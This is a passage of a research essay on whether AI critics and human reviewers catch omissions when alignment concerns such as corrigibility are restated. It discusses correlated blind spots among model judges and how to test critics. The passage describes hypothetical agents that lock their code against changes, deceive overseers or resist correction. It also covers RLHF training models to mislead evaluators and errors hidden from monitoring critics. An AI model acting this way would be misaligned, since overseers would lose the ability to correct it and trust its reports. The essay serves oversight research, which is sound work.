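Judges often did nearly as well with part of the missing material as with all of it. In another test on the constrained requests, acting on the judge's comments lowered the share of constraints satisfied by 12.0 points when the judge was shown none of the constraints. It raised the share by 4.2 points when the judge was shown 63% of them and by 4.8 points when it was shown all of them.

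For answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

This result is less encouraging for omissions, because the selection started from the claims in the answer, and a restatement contains no claim about the part it left out. If a critic searched a long essay for the passages closest to the five shutdown conditions, it would find many about switching agents off but might miss the requirement not to deceive anyone.

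Kumar and colleagues also used a model to separate questions that need a complete answer from those for which any one answer will do. Without the source, the judge found 53% of the errors in answers to the first kind and 71% in answers to the second. Adding the source raised detection by 39 points for the first kind and 25 points for the second, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

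Adding an accurate summary to the source can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues put a human-written summary beside each news article, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.8%, because it flagged many more correct sentences. They think it was flagging facts that the human summary had left out. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. Alignment concerns are more like news articles, since two fair summaries can select different points.

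An author's summary is more likely to cause misses, because it tends to include the same points as the restatement. The critic should therefore get the original text, preferably without the summary. Having the critic write its own summary first may not help either. On long documents, summarizing first lowered the judge's accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though its summaries were mostly faithful.

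### Matching the parts

A critic can have the relevant text and still not use it. Feng and colleagues gave models the definitions and conventions that each textbook set out earlier, but the models failed to locate about three quarters of the faults that involved this material. For example, one textbook states early on that its vector spaces may use real or complex numbers. A later exercise relies on this without repeating it, and a published Lean version of the exercise covered only complex numbers until reviewers corrected it.

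Feng and colleagues' method links phrases in the original to phrases in the formal statement, so the critic must account for each part of the original, including its context and any stated assumptions. An original phrase with no counterpart may be a condition that the formal statement dropped, or just harmless commentary. A formal phrase with no counterpart may be an added restriction. The critic can label each link faithful, unfaithful or undecidable. If no link is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable, the whole statement is undecidable.

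Some evidence suggests that tying objections to particular passages helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for each objection, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found only slightly fewer errors. However, matching is difficult. Even when Feng and colleagues selected a phrase for the models, the models identified its exact set of counterparts only 24.7% of the time.

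The undecidable label is for links whose faithfulness depends on information the critic wasn't given. For example, Euclid's theorem says that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version requires at least two equal sides, so it also covers equilateral triangles. It is faithful if "isosceles" includes equilateral triangles, as many people now assume, but Euclid's definition excludes them. GPT-6 Astra judged the Lean version correctly whenever it was given the convention that applied. Without that information, it called the version faithful rather than undecidable in all three attempts.

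Either definite verdict would be wrong for some readers. An undecidable verdict gives the researcher a question they can answer in one sentence: does "isosceles" include equilateral triangles? This works only if the critic identifies the question. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised almost as many undecidable statements as Astra did, but it was much worse at marking the phrases that made them undecidable. Its F1 score on this was 4.3%, and even Astra scored only 17.4%.

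### An example

Soares and colleagues' account of corrigibility can be broken into six commitments. The first five come from their list of requirements. The sixth comes from the discussion after it, so a critic given only the list would not see it.

| Commitment | Closest shutdown condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system lets programmers turn it off | 1: it shuts down if someone presses the button | Undecidable |
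| 2. It lets programmers alter it | None | Missing |
| 3. It does not manipulate or deceive them | 2 and 3: no incentive to prevent or cause a press | Changed |
| 4. It repairs or reports broken safety measures | None | Missing |
| 5. Systems it creates remain open to correction and shutdown | 4: new agents obey shutdown commands | Changed |
| 6. It has no incentive to resist, so nobody needs to restrain it | 2: no incentive to prevent a press | Kept |

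The first commitment is undecidable because the conditions don't define "shut down". Soares and colleagues assume someone has supplied a definition, and they admit this is unrealistic. Suppose someone presses the button while the agent is putting up a building. The agent could stop its machinery at once and endanger people nearby, or stay active for days while it dismantles its work. Whether the second response counts as letting people turn it off depends on the definition.

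The five conditions don't fully cover the second commitment. Shutting a system down doesn't guarantee that programmers can then alter it, because an agent could lock its own code against changes and still shut down on command. It could also lie about anything that doesn't affect the shutdown button, or keep quiet when the button breaks by itself. Any new agents it created would have to obey shutdown commands but could resist every other correction.

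Marking a commitment as kept doesn't guarantee that a particular formula satisfies it. Soares and colleagues tested a utility function that makes the agent expect the same score whether or not someone presses the button. If U_N is the score for the agent's ordinary goal, the agent ends up maximising

E[U_N | nobody presses the button].

The formula can give the agent a reason to have the button pressed, which violates condition 3. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. A critic that only matched phrases could easily mark condition 3 as satisfied, and showing the mistake would take a separating example like this one.

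### Whose version of the concern?

The table treats the 2015 account as the original concern, but others who work on corrigibility would make a different list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers only problems close to the first requirement and omits deception, repair and preservation. It cites a narrower version by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to cause or prevent a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The five conditions cover everything in Thornley's version and add a condition about new agents.

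By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines corrigibility as allowing updates to any goal at any time, so the missing second commitment is the main point. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a corrigible agent as one that follows a person's instructions without influencing that person inappropriately, which gives much more weight to the third commitment. A critic that adopted any one of these readings without saying so could defend its verdict, but people who hold another reading would still think the verdict wrong.

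Human readers have had the same trouble. In 2019 a researcher proved that a design met six formal properties, five of them from the 2015 paper, and called it corrigible. The researcher assumed readers would take the word to mean those properties, but later found that its meaning was "all over the place". One reader objected that the proof concerned a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour only in some situations. The researcher broadly agreed, but regarded this as normal for a mathematical paper.

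They also disagreed about the button. The reader asked how the agent would distinguish a person pressing it from a rock falling on it, and saw the missing distinction as an unsolved part of the problem. The researcher had left it out to make the design safer. No method of telling people from rocks would be reliable in every emergency, so the agent was designed to stop in both cases.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find similar disagreements about alignment as a whole. Some researchers want systems to do their tasks reliably, some to avoid harm to society, and others to prevent AI from taking over. Training a model to make fewer false statements might help with the first two aims, but it could also make a scheming model more competent. Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three aims, but this doesn't follow, because parts of a single concern can also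 conflict. Soares and colleagues noticed such a tension between conditions 4 and 5, since an agent may have to sacrifice some of its ordinary goal to ensure that the agents it builds will shut down. Still, Jha and colleagues' advice to name the broad ideal separately from the proxy used in an experiment would make a critic's job easier.

A researcher could run the critic once for each reading and report the verdicts separately. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this would work fairly well for textbook statements, because Astra rarely misjudged a reading once someone had spelled it out. For an alignment concern, people would first have to write the readings down, and the critic would miss any they left out. Merging all the readings into one list would avoid having to choose between them, but some of them conflict. For example, one reading might require a button to stop the agent whatever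 presses it, while another requires the button to stop the agent only when a person presses it.

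## Do models and human reviewers miss the same omissions?

A critic that has read everything people wrote about a concern can still miss an omission. A second reviewer, either another model or a person, could catch it, but how much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same omissions.

Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of all omissions, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, knowing what one reviewer missed doesn't help to predict what the other missed. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same omissions. The share that both miss is

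p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

For a good model, p = 0.2 is realistic. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best AI reviewers detected 71% of the errors inserted into astrophysics papers and 81% of those inserted into machine learning papers. With p = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Omissions that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed |
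|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 84% |

One reviewer working alone would miss 20% of omissions. At ρ = 0.8, the second reviewer catches only about 3 of every 20 omissions the first missed.

The correlation is harder to interpret when the reviewers have different miss rates, because it can be low even if one reviewer catches nothing the other misses. Suppose a model misses 20% of omissions and a person misses 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 14% of omissions. If the person misses everything the model misses, both miss the same 20%, which is no better than the model alone, but ρ is only 0.33.

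A human miss rate of 70% is a reasonable assumption. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes three trials in which researchers inserted faults into medical manuscripts and sent them to reviewers. On average, the reviewers found two of eight faults in the first trial, about a third of ten in the second and 2.6 of nine in the third. In the second trial, 68% of reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

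### Errors that models share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends a measure called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. For two models with equal accuracy, error consistency equals ρ. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

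They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Similarity also affected how models judged one another. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. A critic could similarly overrate a restatement written by a model like itself.

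Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies.

However, this measure is a poor guide to shared misses. It starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong, which is the number the formula requires. Also, a critic deciding whether a restatement is faithful can miss an omission only by accepting the restatement, so two critics that both miss it always give the same wrong answer.

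Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured something closer to ρ, with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which response was better in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 4.8%.

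Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Across the six frontier models in the study, pairs from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 1.4 for the three judges above. A group of ten judges, made from five weaker models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5. The conversion describes how precisely the judges can estimate an average, so it doesn't predict how often their majority vote will be right.

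*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation between models' errors in forecasting, but it can't be used as ρ. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. But both errors subtract the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were independent. If two forecasters guessed independently about events that happen half the time, and their guesses averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

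The two Lean judges used by Zhang and colleagues seem even more alike. GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations across all the systems tested, and Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of these (98.7%). But most of the translations were faithful, and two good judges should both accept those, so their agreement on unfaithful translations matters more. If 3 in 70 of the jointly accepted translations are unfaithful, as the expert's audit suggested, both judges missed about 56. Gemini rejected only 17 of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so even if all 17 were unfaithful, it repeated about 56 of GPT-5.2's 73 misses, or 77%. This still doesn't give a value for ρ, because Gemini may just be lenient towards unfaithful translations in general.

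None of these studies measured missed omissions in restatements of alignment concerns, but Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, did test for missing content. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. All 11 missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, and no reviewer asked whether there were other measures.

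Some overlap was likely, since several of the 11 models were versions of the same model or closely related ones. Litvak also doesn't give the total number of deletions, so the share that all 11 missed is unknown. Still, the result is consistent with models being particularly bad at detecting omissions.

Pooling different models did help. Together they caught 93 errors, while running the same model three times found nothing new. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller gain. Its six models together found 83.3% of inserted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best one alone. If the models had missed errors independently, less than 1% would have gone undetected instead of 16.7%. However, a model had generated the errors, and when Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 by hand, they judged seven doubtful or not errors at all, so some of the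 shared misses may have been correct decisions.

Pooling reviewers also produces more comments to sort and check. The 11 reviewers in Litvak's study made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right.

### Whether people overlook different things

The most direct comparison of human and model reviewers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. Another model then compared pairs of criticisms to find those that made the same point about the same part of a paper.

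Criticisms from two different models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 5.1% for a person and a model and 3.4% for two people. Pairing a person with a model therefore seems to produce more varied criticisms than pairing two models. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. The three models together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer raised.

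Other comparisons mostly agree. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that human and AI reviews reach similar overall verdicts but criticise different things. Nguyen and colleagues found that people wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. This is encouraging for alignment, where an omission often affects the whole restatement. But the system that produced most of the AI comments reads a paper one passage at a time, and the comparison left out its overall feedback, which may account for part of the difference.

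Studies like these compare the faults that reviewers report, but two reviewers can report different faults and still miss the same ones. Suppose a paper has 40 faults, ten of which neither a person nor a model can see. Each reports six of the other 30, chosen at random. On average, they will report only about one fault in common, but both will miss all ten that they can't see. Reviewers also leave out faults they have noticed. In the study of *Nature* papers, each model could make at most five criticisms.

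Some evidence suggests that people and models share blind spots. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem can make both fail. People and models answered correctly when soup would get warmer, but both did badly when the soup was on a table and should have got colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models made broadly the same kinds of mistake as people on a set of reasoning tasks, though not necessarily on the same items.

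Spiro also found that, on questions from before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' biases across five subjects resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). If this is right, models may have learned some human errors from human writing. But five subjects is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

People can also miss the same omissions as a model because they trust it. Suppose a person and a model would each miss 20% of omissions independently, but half the time the person accepts the model's approval without checking. Out of 100 omissions, the model misses 20. The person accepts ten of these without checking and misses two of the ten they check, so both miss 12. This is the same result as ρ = 0.5, even though the person and the model don't tend to miss the same omissions when they check independently.

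It is unclear how often reviewers behave like this. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a machine learning conference in which 27% of reviewers changed their reviews after a model commented on them. The revised reviews were longer and more informative, so many of these reviewers may have been right to listen. Spiro looked for deference in 179 forecasting questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but the forecasters' general movement towards the truth could explain this shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. Nobody appears to have measured whether people miss more omissions after a model has told them that a restatement is faithful.

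### The argument that automated research hides its errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared misses could get worse as AI does more alignment research. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish whether the next is safe, and argues that the result could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

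Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is hard to measure because nobody can safely give a powerful system a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave, and someone then has to judge what the results show about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

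Their evidence for flawed judgement is mainly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in an aether that carried light. The argument is reasonable in general, but some restatements are easier to judge than others. When Dunbar and Aaronson restated the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks, a short calculation could show that their version was false. The argument applies best to questions that no calculation can decide, such as whether an uploaded brain counts as a solution to alignment.

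Training on human approval leaves behind the errors people don't see. Suppose, for example, that a model's restatements contain 50 obvious omissions, of which reviewers miss 10%, and ten subtle ones, of which they miss 90%. Reviewers miss 14 of the 60, or 23%. If training then removes each kind of omission at the rate reviewers catch it, five obvious and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers now miss about 61% of these 14.

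The model has improved in this example, since fewer omissions get past the reviewers. But the reviewers' miss rate has nearly tripled, so anyone who relied on the old rate would be far too confident. More omissions would get through in total only if training taught the model new errors that reviewers find convincing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show that this training made models better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks themselves.

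The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* later reported serious faults in the experiment. One task was to answer questions about a story, but the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, wasn't given the story. With these faults fixed, a newer model and other changes to make the setup more realistic, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The rerun covered only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the tests on people.

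This greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The implications for alignment are less clear, because a judge who can't see the story is much like a reviewer who can't tell whether a restatement captures a concern. The original paper also reports that false approvals rose much less when its researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But when the post's researchers restored the missing-information faults and kept their other changes, the model still didn't learn to mislead, and hardly learned anything at all. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result, although the post says it is. The post's researchers do accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

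Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make "alien" mistakes, which reviewers may overlook because people rarely make them. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could see the name. Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide some support for this. They identified 16 weaknesses that models had and human reviewers didn't, including losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files. But human experts found all 16, so the list can't include mistakes that experts couldn't recognise.

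A human reviewer and a model critic may both miss an omission because the critic learned from human writing and makes the same kind of error as people. They may also both miss an omission unlike those people make, because the reviewer has never seen anything like it and the critic resembles the model that made it.

Shared omissions also matter when people combine results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that probability is at least 1 in 20. A restatement can be such an assumption. If ten teams adopt the same definition of deception and it leaves out lying on instruction, all ten can do careful work and reach the same unjustified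 conclusion. The measured correlations between models support this part of the argument best, although Bowkis and colleagues did not measure how often research papers are wrong together.

### When human labels are the answer key

Researchers usually test a critic by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If the critic and the labelers both miss an omission, the critic's acceptance counts as correct, and if only the critic finds it, the finding counts as a false alarm.

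Suppose 100 restatements each have an omission, and human reviewers and the critic each miss 20. The reviewers label the other 80 as unfaithful, so the test can count only the critic's misses among those 80.

| Correlation ρ | Omissions that both miss | Critic's measured miss rate | Real finds recorded as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10% | 8 |
| 0.8 | about 17 | 4% | about 3 |

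The critic's true miss rate is 20% in every row. Its measured miss rate is one-fifth as high in the last row as in the first only because it misses more of the same omissions as the people who wrote the labels. A developer who picks the critic with the best score could therefore choose the one that adds least to human review.

Careful labelling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The expert who checked Zhang and colleagues' accepted translations may have missed some of the same errors as the judges, in which case the judges miss more than the audit suggests. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an agent and a human audit checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A third check resolved the disagreements and found errors on both sides, but it would have missed any error that both had made, because they would have agreed on that claim.

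The same uncertainty affects the studies of correlated errors, because most of them count any disagreement with a human label as an error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The comparison used 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. When Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

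On all the sets that used graded scales, the models also agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. The models may share the same faults, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that the models couldn't know because they saw only the written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that their results can't rule out the second explanation. For alignment, the two explanations call for opposite responses. If several models reject a restatement that experts accept, the models may all have misread the concern, or the experts may all have stopped noticing what the restatement leaves out.

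### Ways to reduce shared misses

One remedy is to give less weight to agreement between similar judges. Hossain and colleagues tested a score for this. If s judges support a verdict and each pair has correlation ρ, the score is

s / √(s + s(s − 1)ρ).

The three frontier models, with a correlation of 0.56, score 1.19. A frontier model paired with a weaker open model scores 1.37, because such pairs had a mean correlation of only 0.07 in the study. By this measure, agreement between those two models counts for more than agreement among the three frontier models. But the score doesn't account for accuracy, and the weaker models were right only about two thirds of the time.

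The discount didn't help much. On eight collections of factual claims, neither this method nor an alternative gave more precise results than a simple majority vote. Low correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues changed the labels so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong more often. The average correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. Estimating the correlations also requires some examples with trusted labels, and the people who supply those labels may miss the same omissions. No weighting of the votes can reveal an omission that every judge has accepted.

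Adding a different kind of check is more promising than adding another judge. Suppose one judge misses 20% of omissions. If a second judge also misses 20%, and their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.8, together they miss 16.8%. A crude test that catches only 16% of omissions would help just as much if its misses were independent of the first judge's, because 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.168.

The methods have to differ in the evidence they use. Jev works quite differently from an ordinary language model, but it was given the same texts and made many of the same errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev for the cases it was confident about and a language model for the rest, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The mechanical checks on Lean statements are a better example to follow, because they don't depend on how anyone reads a sentence and they caught faults that all the readers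 had missed.

For the parts of a concern that exist only in words, the closest equivalent may be a reviewer who understands the concern differently. Someone who thinks corrigibility includes accepting changes to any goal will look for omissions that someone interested only in shutdown would not. The reviewer should write down a verdict before seeing the critic's, to avoid deferring to it. Such a reviewer would not help with an omission that follows from an assumption everyone in the field makes.

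A proof can settle some disagreements no matter how many critics disagree with the result, for example by showing that a trivial program satisfies a conjecture. But people still have to judge whether that program fails to address the concern, and they may all be wrong.

Experiments have a similar limit, because the people who design them can repeat the omission. For example, none of Chen and colleagues' tests for deception covered lying on instruction. In most sciences, later work or practical failures eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the failure that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

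## How can a critic be tested when there is no answer key?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of language models on restatements of alignment concerns. The nearest substitute is a test of whether models can tell good objections from bad ones on questions that have no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if people have no agreed method for settling it but can still make progress by arguing. One of their examples is "Does formalization X faithfully represent intuitive concept Y?", the question a critic must answer about a restatement.

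### Judging objections

The LMCA dataset pairs short texts defending a position with objections to those texts, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated each objection from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target. The hope is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about whether an objection is good.

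In one example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0 to 0.05, because the first premise only reports a belief and the moral claim comes from the second. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A critic of restatements could make the same mistake by reacting to a word rather than to its role in the argument.

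Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 objections. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by a weighted average of 0.139, and those of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Four to six experts rated each of 52 objections chosen at random from the dataset, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. The experts largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views of its conclusion. Their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 from the group's average, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The comparison is biased towards the experts because their own ratings make up the average, but it suggests that experts can often agree about objections to a restatement without first agreeing about the concern.

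Models have improved since then. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) enlarged LMCA to 1,461 objections and combined it with two other tests. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the combined score, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on it, even if it was perfect on the other two. The ceiling for LMCA alone is about 85.

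Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The correlation would stay the same if the model rated every objection 0.2 higher, so nobody can calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate from the score.

The models also start from a finished objection, whereas a critic has to think of one. To test this, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new objection and another grade it after seeing rated examples. They describe the grades as fairly accurate but don't yet include them in the index.

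RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a task closer to finding missing content. Given a passage and the conclusion of a moral argument, a model has to recover the premises that support the conclusion. Across the study, twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. But another model did the grading, and its agreement with a human rater was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some apparent failures may be grading errors.

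### Where known answers could come from

Researchers can create an answer key by planting the faults themselves. They take a faithful restatement, delete a condition and ask the critic what is missing, much as Mohammad and Sheikh did with Lean statements in DriftBench. A theorem by Dunbar and Aaronson would make a good test item. It gives conditions under which a random neural network has nearly independent outputs on different inputs, and one condition is that no input is a multiple of another. Without that condition the theorem is false, because in a tanh network of the kind they describe, the outputs on x and −x are exact opposites. A critic that names this pair has found the omission, and anyone can check its answer.

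Some deletions do no harm, or do harm only under one reading. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, in which a verifier uses advice to recognise circuits with a very unlikely property, limits the advice to polynomial length. If the verifier's running time may grow with the length of the advice, deleting this limit makes the conjecture trivial, because a huge advice string would give the verifier time to run the circuit on every relevant input. If its running time depends only on the size of the circuit, the deletion changes nothing, because the verifier could read only a polynomial amount of advice anyway. Researchers should therefore have a separating example for every deletion they count as a fault.

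Planted faults are also probably easier to find than natural ones. A deletion leaves a gap in something the author had thought through, while a natural omission is often something the author never considered. In Mei and Douglas's tests, direct reading caught 97% of planted alterations and 88% of errors from the project's history, but with only 17 historical errors, the difference could be due to chance.

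Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research that a model can't have seen because it appeared after the model's training data ends. Researchers could show a critic a restatement as it stood before anyone found the fault, and see whether the critic finds it. This would test the critic on faults that occurred naturally, but the result would be valid only if the model hasn't seen the answers. If a model remembers 15 of 30 historical faults and can find 40% of the others unaided, it will get 21 right, for an apparent success rate of 70%.

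ARC published the faults in its early drafts in February 2025, so current models may well have learned them in training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data in some experiments. This makes more past research available, but the results might not apply to current models. The historical record also contains only the faults that somebody noticed, so researchers can't assume that a restatement is sound because nobody has criticised it.

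Dunbar and Aaronson's version of ARC's conjecture partly avoids the problem that a model may have memorised the answer. They proposed it in October 2025 as a promising candidate, but about 37% of random networks have the property that is supposed to be rare. A model that had memorised their proposal would still have to find this flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people. Non-experts would assess restatements with and without the critic's help, and experts would supply the correct verdicts. This would show whether a critic helps people who can't check its work. Everyone could be in that position if models become much better than people at alignment research. But questions that experts can settle may differ from those they disagree on, and the experts may have blind spots.

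Expert ratings also take a lot of time. A rating in LMCA takes about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts are short, so at that speed the 2,140 ratings in the enlarged dataset would take roughly 180 to 535 hours. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 in place of a human expert to train the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to write experiment plans for alignment research proposals. The paper's best method matched the results of training directly on Opus's scores while using a tenth as many of its judgements. This was a reasonable way to study how to save expert time, but it measured quality by Opus's approval. A test of critics that used Opus's judgements as its answer key would count a restatement as faithful whenever Opus overlooked what it had dropped.

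Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to catch them with an agent's help. For restatements, the first team could write a flawed version and argue persuasively for it. The contest would show how well a critic handles omissions chosen to escape it, but the result would depend heavily on the first team's skill at hiding them. The second team would also know that there was something to find, so the organisers should mix in sound restatements. They should also ask the first team to submit a separating example before the search begins, so that nobody can dispute afterwards whether the omission was real.

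Inconsistent answers can reveal some mistakes without an answer key. Besides LMCA, the index by Cooper and colleagues includes 567 checks of whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. A critic should also give the same verdict on equivalent restatements. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* applies ARC's 99% condition only to circuits that lack the unlikely property. This makes no real difference as long as the property is rare, so a critic that accepts one wording and rejects the other is wrong about at least one of them. However, a critic that accepted everything would pass this test, so consistency can't replace known answers.

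### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose 20 of 100 restatements omit part of the original concern, and a critic catches 90% of these but also rejects 20% of the sound ones. It rejects 18 faulty restatements and 16 sound ones, so only 53% of its rejections are right. Reporting only the 90% would make this critic sound much better than it is. Overall accuracy would also be a poor guide, because the critic is right about 82 of the 100 restatements, only two more than if it had accepted them all.

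The share of a critic's rejections that are correct depends partly on how many restatements in the test are faulty. Researchers should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of how common omissions are.

A small test can't measure either rate well. If a critic's true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all of 30 independent faults is

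(1 − m)³⁰.

This is 21% when m is 5% and still 4% when m is 10%. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes the probability 0.05, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

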